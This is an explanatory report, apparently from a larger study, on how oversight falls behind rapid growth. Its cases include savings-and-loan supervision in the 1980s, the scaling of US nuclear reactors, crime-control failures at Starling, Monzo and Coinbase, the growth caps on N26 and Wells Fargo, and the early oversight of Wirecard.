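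In the year of the sorting, the fast growers were more profitable than the slow growers and set aside less for bad loans. Three years later, they were less profitable and set aside more. Growth in other kinds of assets did not predict poor returns, and neither mergers nor the state of the regional economy explained the pattern. Fahlenbrach and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2018.

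Fahlenbrach and colleagues think it more likely that the banks were too optimistic than that managers knew the loans were bad and hid it, perhaps to increase their bonuses. In a summary of their work, they note that the later results also surprised stock analysts, and that many banks grew fast in some years and slowly in others, which does not fit the idea that the firms were permanently reckless.

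The study shows that a supervisor can't rely on a fast-growing bank's profits, loss provisions or share price to reveal trouble in time. The growth rate is a better early warning, and a supervisor can see it without assessing individual loans. The study does not measure supervision, so it cannot show that more examiners would have helped.

### The growth limit and the new payroll

After Empire failed in March 1984, the Board limited how fast S&Ls could grow. Under the new rule, an S&L with too little capital could grow only by the interest it credited to existing deposits. An S&L with enough capital needed a supervisor's approval to grow more than 25% a year. The FDIC credits the rule with cutting the industry's growth from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985. In January 1985 the Board also limited direct investments, such as property or shares, to 10% of an S&L's assets unless the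 Board approved more.

During 1985 the Board got around the budget office by moving its examiners onto the payroll of the twelve Home Loan Banks, which could hire and pay without the federal limits. GAO's *Federal Home Loan Bank Board's Financial Statements for 1985 and 1984* (1986) records a significant drop in the Board's own income and expenses as a result. The move solved the staffing problem, but the examiners now worked for organisations owned by the S&Ls they examined.

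By then most of the damage was done. The limit applied only to new growth and could not undo loans S&Ls had already made, many of them on buildings that nobody would want once property prices fell. The Board had noticed in 1984 that some fast-growing S&Ls were abusing their new powers, but the industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought its attempts to restrain them.

The Board's own accounting rules also held it back, because it could not step in until an S&L was insolvent under those rules. At the end of 1984 only 71 S&Ls were insolvent by that measure, although 695 were insolvent counting only tangible assets. Even those 71 had $14.8 billion in assets, and the insurance fund, with $5.6 billion, could not afford to close them. Two years later the number had risen to 225. Congress did not provide enough money to close the insolvent firms until 1989, in a law that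 also abolished the Board and its insurance fund.

### Leniency, incentives and examiner numbers

*The Savings and Loan Debacle Twenty-Five Years Later* (Steinreich, 2014) observes that economists still disagree about what caused the crisis. Many would rank the number of examiners well below other causes. They think the main mistake came earlier, when the government let hundreds of insolvent S&Ls stay open and gamble with insured money. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, less than a sixth of the final bill. Regulators did not need more examiners to find these S&Ls, because their balance sheets showed the problem. But the deposit insurance fund had only about a quarter of the money needed to close them, and the administration refused to spend more.

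The $25 billion is a rough estimate because the commission assumed that each firm's debts exceeded its tangible assets by 10%. Some of the firms might have recovered, since lower interest rates returned many traditional S&Ls to profit in 1983. But even if the estimate were doubled, the saving would be large. The extra failures that Kandrac and Schlusche attribute to the loss of supervisors cost $5.4 billion, about 3% of the total. The $5.4 billion covers only one district and leaves out any extra cost of failures that would have happened anyway.

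More recent evidence also shows that strictness matters separately from staffing. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors foresaw most failures. Some banks alternated between federal examiners and more lenient state ones, so which kind they had when the 2008 financial crisis began was largely a matter of chance. Supervisors closed the more strictly supervised banks about a year sooner, and the insurer's losses on them were lower by about 9% of the banks' assets, compared with an average loss of 23%. The strictly supervised banks also lent less, which is a drawback in a recession.

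However, bad incentives alone cannot explain what happened in the ninth district. S&Ls in every district had the same deposit insurance and federal accounting rules, but only the ninth lost its supervisors. The incentives gave S&Ls a reason to gamble, and the lack of supervision affected how far they went. Thin staffing also caused some of the leniency, since a Board with five enforcement lawyers had to settle cases that a larger office could have fought.

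Mutual savings banks, which the FDIC insured, had similar trouble with interest rates in the early 1980s. The FDIC was lenient with some of them too, but it limited their growth, supervised them closely and had the money to close the worst. Their failures cost far less than those of the S&Ls. Leniency did the most harm at the S&Ls, where insolvent firms could also grow quickly with little supervision.

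## Nuclear reactors that grew faster than operating experience

In the late 1960s, US electricity companies ordered dozens of nuclear reactors, many of them about five times the size of any that engineers had experience running. ValuJet, by contrast, had expanded with types of aircraft that other airlines had flown for decades.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed the reactors. A 1954 law also required it to promote nuclear power, and it ran the weapons programme as well. In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its safety work. NRC historians wrote the main accounts of the period. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) is the shorter one. J. Samuel Walker's history of the years 1963 to 1971 gives a fuller account in the chapter "The Nuclear Industry and the Bandwagon Market" and those that follow it.

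### The order boom

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers to other utilities. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but they persuaded utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Worries about air pollution from coal also helped persuade utilities.

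| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

(The short history counts four orders in 1965.)

Larger plants were expected to produce cheaper electricity, so manufacturers went from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, even though operating experience extended only to about 200 megawatts. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", which meant scaling up the components instead of waiting to see how a smaller plant performed. It had seemed to work for coal plants since the early 1950s, but by the late 1960s utilities were finding that their biggest coal units did not run like the old ones.

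Oyster Creek, a 500-megawatt plant, began operating in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In those six years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Anything engineers learned from running Oyster Creek would come too late for those designs.

### Workload, staff and licensing times

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, or roughly 48% a year, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, or roughly 8% a year. By 1970 each employee had 4.7 times as much work as in 1965. At the 1965 pace, the staff could have covered only about 21% of the work, close to the three-year result in the earlier worked example.

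Every plant needed a licence, so formal coverage did not fall that far, but the strain caused delays. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Since the wait grew much less than the workload per person, reviewers probably spent fewer hours on each case, even as the cases became harder.

The AEC's regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Only 32 engineers reviewed reactor applications in 1964. Their number more than doubled by the end of 1967, but then Presidents Johnson and Nixon limited federal hiring, and the regulatory staff almost stopped growing. In 1969 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, personally asked Nixon for money to hire more regulators, with little success. As at the FAA's Atlanta office and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the people who saw the shortage did not control the budget.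 According to the NRC's longer history, other parts of the AEC saw an advantage in keeping the regulatory staff small, isolated and overworked.

In 1965 a panel made up mostly of nuclear company executives and consultants urged the AEC to cut the time for a permit to about six months. In 1967 Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, answered industry complaints about slow reviews by saying that his staff could issue an uncontested permit in seven months if it received a perfect application, but it had never received one.

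The AEC also saved time by licensing in two steps. A company could start building once it gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could answer the remaining technical questions before it applied for an operating license. This meant that a company could discover a problem when the plant was already half built.

### How size changed the safety question

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Control rods stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the core continues to decay, and at first this produces about 7% as much heat as the reactor does at full power. Reactors turn roughly a third of their heat into electricity, so a plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity starts with about 40 megawatts of decay heat, and an 1,100-megawatt plant starts with about 230 megawatts. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes,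 decay heat alone can melt the core.

Engineers were confident that in small reactors the containment building, a steel or concrete shell around the reactor, would hold even if the fuel melted. They lost that confidence as reactors grew, because a larger core produced more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor, a scenario engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". It might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release substances that could explode.

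Containment had been a separate last defence against failures in the other systems. Now a meltdown could also destroy the containment, so the public's safety depended on preventing a meltdown. The emergency core cooling system was meant to do this by flooding the core with water if the normal supply failed, but nobody had tested such a system at anything near full size.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who by law reviewed every application, was the first to press the problem. In the summer of 1966 it asked the manufacturers of two large proposed reactors, Dresden III and Indian Point II, what would happen after a meltdown. Neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a sure way to contain one. The committee approved both plants with better emergency cooling, but drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop reactors that could withstand a meltdown even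 if the cooling failed.

The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter, partly because they feared the public would misunderstand it. Seaborg offered a task force instead, and the committee agreed over the protests of some members. Six of the task force's members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Its chairman, William Ergen, warned that with this membership the report might be too optimistic. The task force still concluded in October 1967 that containment could fail if emergency cooling failed.

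The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned a test reactor in Idaho to show what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. The AEC hoped to have it ready by 1965, but it was still under construction in 1969. Weak management, a design change and reduced funding all delayed the project, and the AEC diverted safety research money to a more advanced type of reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break that had let the original coolant escape. The apparatus differed from a real reactor in design as well as size, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind the licences the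 AEC had already issued.

### The cooling hearings and the limit of 1973

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. Critics called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared their doubts.

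The AEC therefore held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. They began in early 1972, filled 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. With the test reactor years late, lawyers and witnesses argued over a question the AEC had meant to answer by experiment. The hearings made public how much the AEC's experts disagreed. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

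On 5 March 1973, while the hearings were still going on, the AEC announced that it would limit reactors in new applications to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission (1973) gave its reasons in a regulatory guide that December. New plants had grown from about 600 electrical megawatts in 1965 to just over 1,300 in 1973, and each increase brought design changes that staff had to review and that kept the industry from settling on standard designs. The first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were also only just starting up, and the AEC wanted to see how they ran.

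The size limit would last until at least January 1979. The AEC promised two years' notice before considering larger reactors, and said it would first examine the operating record of large plants. This made further scaling depend on operating experience as well as time, which is relevant to proposed waiting periods in AI development.

The AEC's size limit was a mild pause. The AEC set it near the largest size that companies were already proposing, so utilities could keep ordering plants bigger than any with an operating record, and it didn't limit how many they ordered. The limit did spare reviewers from assessing ever larger designs, but its effect on safety is hard to judge because the boom soon ended. Utilities ordered no new plants after 1978, so there was little demand for larger ones when the date arrived. The limit remained in place for decades after it had stopped serving its purpose,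 until the NRC withdrew it in a Federal Register notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007).

### A new regulator and Three Mile Island

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had been saying since 1955 that a separate safety regulator might make sense "in five or ten years". Congress created one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in 1974, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. But Nixon had asked for the reorganisation after the Arab oil embargo because he hoped it would speed up licensing. When the NRC opened in January 1975, it had no duty to promote the industry, but it inherited the AEC's assumptions about how accidents would happen.

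On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not clearly show that the valve was open. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted before experts realised what had happened and flooded the core with water.

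The containment held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. This was better than the experts of the 1960s had feared, although water did reach the core again before all of it melted. The AEC and the industry had focused for years on large pipe breaks, but this accident began with a small fault that the operators made far worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson, so in 1979 overseers were not using useful operating experience that the industry already had.

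President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. In October 1979 it reported that the main problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment, and it criticised the NRC for putting the licensing of plants ahead of safety at those already running. The NRC tightened operator training, set up an office to study operating data, and increased the number of resident inspectors to at least two at each site.

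### The industry's own inspectors

Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that they incorporated it before Kemeny's commission issued its final report, though some accounts credit the commission with the idea. According to slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, the commission called for standards, shared experience, training and simulators, much of which INPO now provides. INPO's staff visit plants, accredit training programmes and circulate lessons from faults at other plants.

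GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. INPO depends on peer pressure, which works because an accident at one plant could ruin every nuclear company. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh says INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the NRC's.

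There is reasonable evidence that INPO improved how plants run. Camacho cites 1998 modelling by MIT researchers, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But even Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in plants' output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. The evidence that INPO prevented serious accidents is weaker. The United States has had nothing comparable to Three Mile Island since, but such accidents are rare, and the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years. INPO also built its record in an industry that had stopped ordering new plants, so it has never had to keep up with a boom like that of the 1960s.

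### Whether regulation overcorrected

Many supporters of nuclear power think regulators went from doing too little to doing too much. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts got its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners applied to build it, and cost $39 million for 175 megawatts. The same process took from 1973 to 1990 for Seabrook in New Hampshire, which cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation.

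Some rules seem to have added little safety. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases. The AEC still proposed in 1971 to cut the permitted levels about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

But Seabrook is an extreme case, with long legal battles and a dispute over evacuation plans in neighbouring Massachusetts. Regulation was only one cause of delay. *Nuclear regulation*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, notes that building and licensing a reactor came to take 12 years or more, but finds that shortages at suppliers were as much of a bottleneck as licensing before 1972, and that utilities caused the delays after 1974. The rules that followed Three Mile Island cannot explain why orders stopped, since the last ones came in 1978, before the accident,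 but they could have raised the cost of plants under construction. Some of that expense came from approving designs before answering the safety questions, because it costs more to alter a half-built plant than to revise its design before construction.

The view that regulation went too far is now US policy. A White House spokesperson told E&E News that the regulatory regime had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades (*How the NRC lost its independence*). The NRC has sped up some reviews, and Senator Whitehouse noted that it issued a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor months ahead of schedule (*Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*, 2026). It is also losing staff. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, favours keeping further changes narrow, because the agency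 and the companies it oversees can take years to adapt to a sweeping reorganisation.

Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to build. But many of the companies now designing reactors have never built one. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to start up new reactors quickly had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Others said they might join later, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit.

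## App-based banks and a crypto exchange whose crime controls fell behind

The link between fast growth and weak controls also appears in large samples of ordinary companies. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, studied 779 US-listed firms that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and 2005. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls serious enough that a major misstatement could go undetected. These firms tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker and more complex than others, and were more likely to be growing rapidly or restructuring. Rahman and Marjerison (2020), in *Sustaining competitive advantage through good governance and fiscal controls*, reviewed three decades of such research and listed rapid growth and restructuring as one of five main groups of causes.

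Growth appears on the list alongside size, age and complexity, which suggests that it matters even after accounting for growing firms often being young and small. But growth is a weak predictor of whether any single firm will report a material weakness. According to Glass Lewis' *Materially Weak* (2007), 10% of US public companies reported one in 2005 and 8.8% in 2006. If fast growth doubled a 10% risk, four out of five fast-growing firms would still report no material weakness. Doyle and colleagues also found that the most serious weaknesses, which affect a whole company, were concentrated in small, young and financially weak firms.

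Those studies concern accounting. Banks' controls against financial crime offer a closer view of the problem, because every new customer adds to the work.

### How a bank checks for crime

NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), a settlement between New York State's financial regulator and the crypto exchange Coinbase, describes the usual process for detecting financial crime. When someone opens an account, the bank verifies who they are, asks what the account is for, and gives them a risk rating. High-risk customers, such as some politicians and people with links to certain countries, get a deeper check that covers where their money comes from. Software then monitors each customer's transactions and raises an alert when it detects unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in the amounts. A trained reviewer decides whether the activity is suspicious, and if it is, a US firm has 30 days to report it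 to the government.

Banks also screen for sanctions by comparing customers' names with a government list of people whose assets they must freeze. They have to repeat the comparison as the list changes.

Software can match names and raise alerts for millions of customers at little extra cost, but people have to do the deeper checks, judge the alerts and test whether the software works, which can be a lot of work. When the British bank Starling rescreened its 3.5 million customers in 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts. A review of some 4 million past payments produced 796,000 alerts, about one for every five payments.

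The steps also depend on each other. A bank that never asked what a customer planned to do with an account will struggle to tell which of that customer's transactions are unusual.

### Starling's sanctions list

Starling and Monzo are British banks that have no branches and open accounts through a phone app. Both received their licences in 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms behave, later fined both for weak controls against crime.

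Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, doubling roughly every eleven months. Its incoming payments from abroad, which carry more sanctions risk than domestic ones, rose from 385 in 2017 to over a million in 2023.

The most striking failure in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling was a configuration error that had little to do with workload. Because of the error, made in July 2017, the screening software compared customers only with sanctioned people who were UK citizens or residents, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names on the list. The error lasted five and a half years, and at least one sanctioned person opened an account. The same error could have happened at a bank that never grew, but far fewer customers would have gone without proper screening.

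Starling had no formal way of testing the software and did not track how many alerts it produced. Between July 2022 and late January 2023, the software produced none for individual customers, and nobody noticed until the compliance department reviewed the whole system.

The FCA nearly found the error in March 2021, when it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to have links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. It told Starling to update the policy and consider screening more widely. Starling found the faulty configuration 22 months later. In November 2018, Starling's internal auditors had also reported significant gaps in its crime controls, but the FCA was concerned that Starling had not properly told its board or the FCA about them.

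Other faults did come from growth. Starling checked its customers against the sanctions list only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was much smaller. It has since moved to daily screening.

### Monzo's missing customer information

Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. It asked new customers very little because, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), it wanted people to sign up with minimal "friction" and expected to catch criminals later by monitoring their transactions.

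From October 2018 to August 2020, the period the FCA examined for these failings, Monzo did not ask customers what their accounts were for, and it rated personal customers "No Identified Risk" by default. In early 2019 it also stopped requiring a check on their addresses, having decided that failing the check was not a reliable sign of criminality. Monzo's own figures suggest otherwise, since 47% of the customers it considered higher risk had failed the check, compared with about 20% of its current account customers. Some customers gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own offices. Monzo restored the check in July 2020.

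Transaction monitoring could not make up for the missing information. In the first half of 2019, reviewers closed 45% of alerts as "undecided". An outside expert, whom the FCA required Monzo to appoint, later checked 30 alerts that reviewers had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome of 14. The sample was small, but the expert also found that the system did not show reviewers which transactions had triggered an alert.

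Monzo had several warnings that its controls were weak. The FCA raised the lack of customer information in December 2017, when the bank was still small. Monzo's compliance staff raised it again a year later, and in 2019 they called it a "regulatory breach". In August 2018, Monzo compared a sample of almost 70,000 customers with a fraud database that UK firms share, and 8.7% matched. Monzo did not start using the database to check new customers until July 2020.

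The FCA did not restrict Monzo until August 2020, 32 months after its first letter. By then, Monzo had already opened accounts for customers it had checked poorly. It later reviewed 217,000 customers and closed the accounts of 44,163 of them.

### The limits on high-risk customers

At the FCA's request, each bank agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it repaired its controls. Monzo's restriction began in August 2020 and Starling's in September 2021, but both banks breached their restrictions many times.

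Starling opened 54,359 accounts in breach of its limit. Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of its limit by June 2022. Of these, 26,325 were for high-risk customers, and Monzo had skipped required steps for the rest. Monzo also failed to apply some of its new checks, or applied them to the wrong information, in cases connected to another 167,444 accounts. It estimates that these mistakes may have let in 34,262 high-risk customers.

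The limits required the banks to turn away high-risk customers, but both banks were under restriction because they were bad at recognising such customers. To help, the FCA listed about 20 kinds of customer that counted as high-risk, but the banks still had to build the checks. Monzo overlooked applications that were already in progress when its limit began. Starling let back in 294 customers whom it had expelled over concerns about financial crime.

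Poor communication made this worse. Starling's engineers, who had to change the software, did not know the limit existed. Its internal auditors did not learn of it until late 2022, more than a year after it began. Several senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible, and some of the information they received was about getting the limit reduced or removed. Key employees at Monzo were also unaware of their bank's limit, and in February 2021 the bank assured the FCA that it had found no systemic problems.

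Frequent testing helped more than the original agreement had. Starling began daily tests in January 2023 and automated them by the end of May. Breaches then fell sharply, but Starling did not report a month without one until April 2024.

The FCA could not easily have caught the breaches itself. It wrote in the Monzo notice that it is "generally reliant on firms to ensure their own compliance" with such limits. Its usual formula, based on revenue from the accounts involved, gave a penalty of only £805,250 for Monzo's breach of the limit. The FCA added £10 million, partly to keep other banks from concluding that growth was worth the risk. After discounts for settling, Monzo paid £21.1 million in total and Starling £29 million.

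### Coinbase and its hired reviewers

Coinbase had a more direct problem with volume. Compared with January 2020, it signed up fifteen times as many customers in May 2021 and handled twenty-five times as many transactions in November 2021. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old, and over 14,000 customers were waiting for a deeper check.

Some of Coinbase's weaknesses predated the surge in its business. NYDFS had examined the company's records from mid-2018 to the end of 2019 and found serious deficiencies. The files on ordinary customers often held little more than a copy of a photo ID. Coinbase hired a consultant and began fixing the problems, but the fixes did not keep up with the growth of its business.

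In late 2021 Coinbase promised to clear its backlog of alerts by the end of February 2022, and it brought in more than 1,000 outside contractors. In April it told NYDFS that the backlog was gone. But it had not adapted its training to so many people or properly recorded who attended, and at first it had no system for auditing the contractors' own quality checks. An audit firm then sampled the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the audit, including 96% of 186 alerts of a particular type at one contractor. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again.

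Coverage therefore rose to 100% within months, but many of the reviews were worthless. The earlier worked example showed how much training slows an overseer that is trying to catch up, and Coinbase shows the danger of rushing that training. An overseer that counted only completed reviews would have concluded that the problem was solved. NYDFS did not hear about the errors until July 2022.

Coinbase reported some suspicious activity more than six months after first learning of it, and NYDFS found signs of possible money laundering and drug trafficking among transactions that Coinbase had not reviewed in time. In January 2023 Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and to spend another $50 million on its controls over two years. NYDFS kept an independent monitor at the company for at least another year.

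### Weak controls at established banks

Slower-growing banks also fail to guard against financial crime. In the Monzo notice, the FCA lists earlier cases against Standard Bank, Barclays and Deutsche Bank for weak controls on money laundering. The FCA counted Monzo's fine as its tenth in four years against a bank for financial crime failings. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), 75 of the FCA's 130 open enforcement cases concerned financial crime.

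The business model is another possible explanation. In 2021 the FCA reviewed six app-based banks with over 8 million customers between them and found that most did not ask about customers' income and occupation. A quick sign-up with few questions attracts customers, and the UK government had warned in 2020 that it might also attract criminals. The business model may therefore have caused both the growth and the weak checks at these banks.

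More reviewers would have helped Coinbase if it had trained them properly, but they would have done little about Starling's faulty sanctions list. At Monzo, additional reviewers would still have lacked the information they needed. However, both British banks were short of experienced compliance staff, and a better-staffed department might have found the faults sooner or argued more successfully for fixing them.

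### Growth caps at N26 and Wells Fargo

Regulators elsewhere have used growth caps that are easier to enforce, because anyone with access to a bank's records can count its new customers or add up its assets.

| Bank | What the regulator limited | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo | New accounts for high-risk customers | August 2020 to February 2025 | Tens of thousands of breaches |
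| Starling | New accounts for high-risk customers | From September 2021, still in force in September 2024 | 54,359 accounts opened in breach |
| N26 | New customers, to 50,000 a month and later 60,000 | Late 2021 to May 2024 | Customer growth stalled |
| Wells Fargo | Total assets, to $1.95 trillion | February 2018 to June 2025 | Assets barely changed |

N26 is an app-based bank in Berlin. The German regulator, BaFin, fined it €4.25 million in June 2021 for reporting suspicious transactions late, and that October ordered it to take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month. In its announcement, *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), BaFin blamed the bank's weak risk management on its "substantial growth" and argued that a cap would free staff and money for checking customers and reviewing transactions. According to Banking Dive, N26 had been signing up about 170,000 customers a month, so the limit cut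 its intake by about 70%. BaFin also capped the bank's mortgage lending and appointed a special commissioner within the bank to monitor the fixes.

Before the cap could be lifted, N26 had to make enough progress on its deficiencies to satisfy BaFin, which consulted the commissioner. The announcement did not set a date or a numerical target. The cap ended on 1 June 2024, after about two and a half years.

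The growth limits were costly. If N26 had kept signing up 170,000 people a month, it would have added roughly 3.5 million more customers while the limits were in place, though many might never have used their accounts. AML Intelligence (2025) reports that co-founder Valentin Stalf put the lost growth at "billions" of euros. He had an obvious interest in the question. For comparison, investors had valued the whole bank at €7.7 billion in 2021. N26 also spent over €100 million on compliance in two years, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024). Demand remained after the limits were lifted, and within months the bank was adding more than 200,000 customers a month and had made its first quarterly profit (Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26* (2024)).

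BaFin was satisfied enough with N26's controls to lift the cap in 2024, but days earlier it had fined the bank €9.2 million for again filing reports of suspicious activity late, in 2022, when the cap was already in force. A special audit in 2024 then found further serious deficiencies. In December 2025 BaFin demanded extra capital, appointed another monitor and banned new mortgage business in the Netherlands. O'Donoghue (2025) quotes BaFin as citing problems particularly in risk management, complaint handling and the organisation of lending. These problems differ at least partly from the late reports of 2021, so they do not prove that the first repairs failed, but they suggest that N26 had fixed specific faults without becoming good at managing risk in general. dpa-AFX's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026) reports that the bank now has about six million revenue-generating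 customers and wants at least twice as many by 2030.

In February 2018, the US Federal Reserve capped the assets of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, mainly to press it to reform. The cap followed scandals over how the bank treated customers, rather than a young firm's growth beyond its controls. The conditions for lifting it were more explicit than N26's. Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management, and an outside firm had to review the improvements before the Federal Reserve carried out its own review. The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously to lift the cap but kept other parts of the 2018 order in force, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

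The Federal Reserve kept its cap on Wells Fargo's assets for more than seven years. Other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% over roughly the same period, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025). At even the slowest of those rates, Wells Fargo would have added about $360 billion. The long wait suggests that the Federal Reserve took its conditions for lifting the cap seriously, but it could also mean that a bank of that size is slow to reform even under pressure. Nobody can say how quickly Wells Fargo would have changed without the cap.

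Both caps gave managers a reason to repair controls, which fines had not done, because the bank could not grow until it satisfied the regulator. Like the 1985 growth limit on savings and loans, the caps did not directly affect business already on the books. N26 still had to monitor the customers it had accepted before its cap, and its late reports in 2022 suggest that slower growth did not quickly make that monitoring manageable.

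## Wirecard: auditors and supervisors of a fast-growing payments company

Wirecard, a company near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, Germany's leading share index. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had reported holding in the Philippines probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion.

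Wirecard appears to have invented much of its business, and its overseers spent years examining documents that described this business. Monzo and Starling, by contrast, had real customers but checked them badly. The most detailed account of what Wirecard's overseers did is *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), in which the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA) reviewed how Germany had supervised the company's accounts.

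### Reported growth and real growth

| Year | Revenue (€ million) | Net profit (€ million) | Cash (€ million) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 272 | 54 | 185 | 500 |
| 2012 | 395 | 73 | 358 | 674 |
| 2014 | 601 | 108 | 695 | 1,750 |
| 2016 | 1,028 | 267 | 1,333 | 3,766 |
| 2018 | 2,016 | 347 | 2,720 | 5,154 |

The figures Wirecard published show revenue growing about 28% a year, which is fast for a large company but much slower than ValuJet or Starling grew.

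Wirecard owned a bank with a licence to process card payments in Europe. In many other countries it had no licence, so it said it passed customers to partner companies, the three largest of which were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard counted the fees those customers paid as its own revenue. It also promised to cover the partners' losses, and said it had set money aside for this in escrow accounts managed by trustees. The arrangement gave Wirecard a reason for keeping so much of its cash in accounts it did not directly control.

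In April 2019 the *Financial Times* (FT) reported, based on internal documents, that the three partners had supplied over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its operating profit before depreciation. If none of that business existed, and all of Wirecard's 2010 revenue was genuine, its real revenue grew by at most 11% a year between 2010 and 2016. The missing €1.9 billion was also more than the total net profit Wirecard reported from 2010 to 2018, about €1.4 billion.

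Some of Wirecard's growth was real. It bought companies around the world and its workforce grew tenfold, so its controls could have fallen behind even if its managers had been honest.

### The company's own checks

The first layer of oversight found evidence of forgery and falsified accounts in 2018. Wirecard had commissioned the law firm Rajah & Tann to investigate its Singapore office, and the firm described the evidence in a preliminary report. A whistle-blower gave documents from the case to the Financial Times. In March 2019 Wirecard announced that the investigation was complete and that errors had affected its 2017 revenue by €1.5 million, about a thousandth of the total.

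KPMG, another accounting firm, later found that key parts of the Singapore operation had no internal control system, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. A company that grows by acquisition can easily end up without such controls, but their absence does not explain the forged contracts. A compliance officer who found the forgeries still had to report to the managers whose results depended on them.

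German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019. That October, after the FT published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious, the two boards together hired KPMG to investigate.

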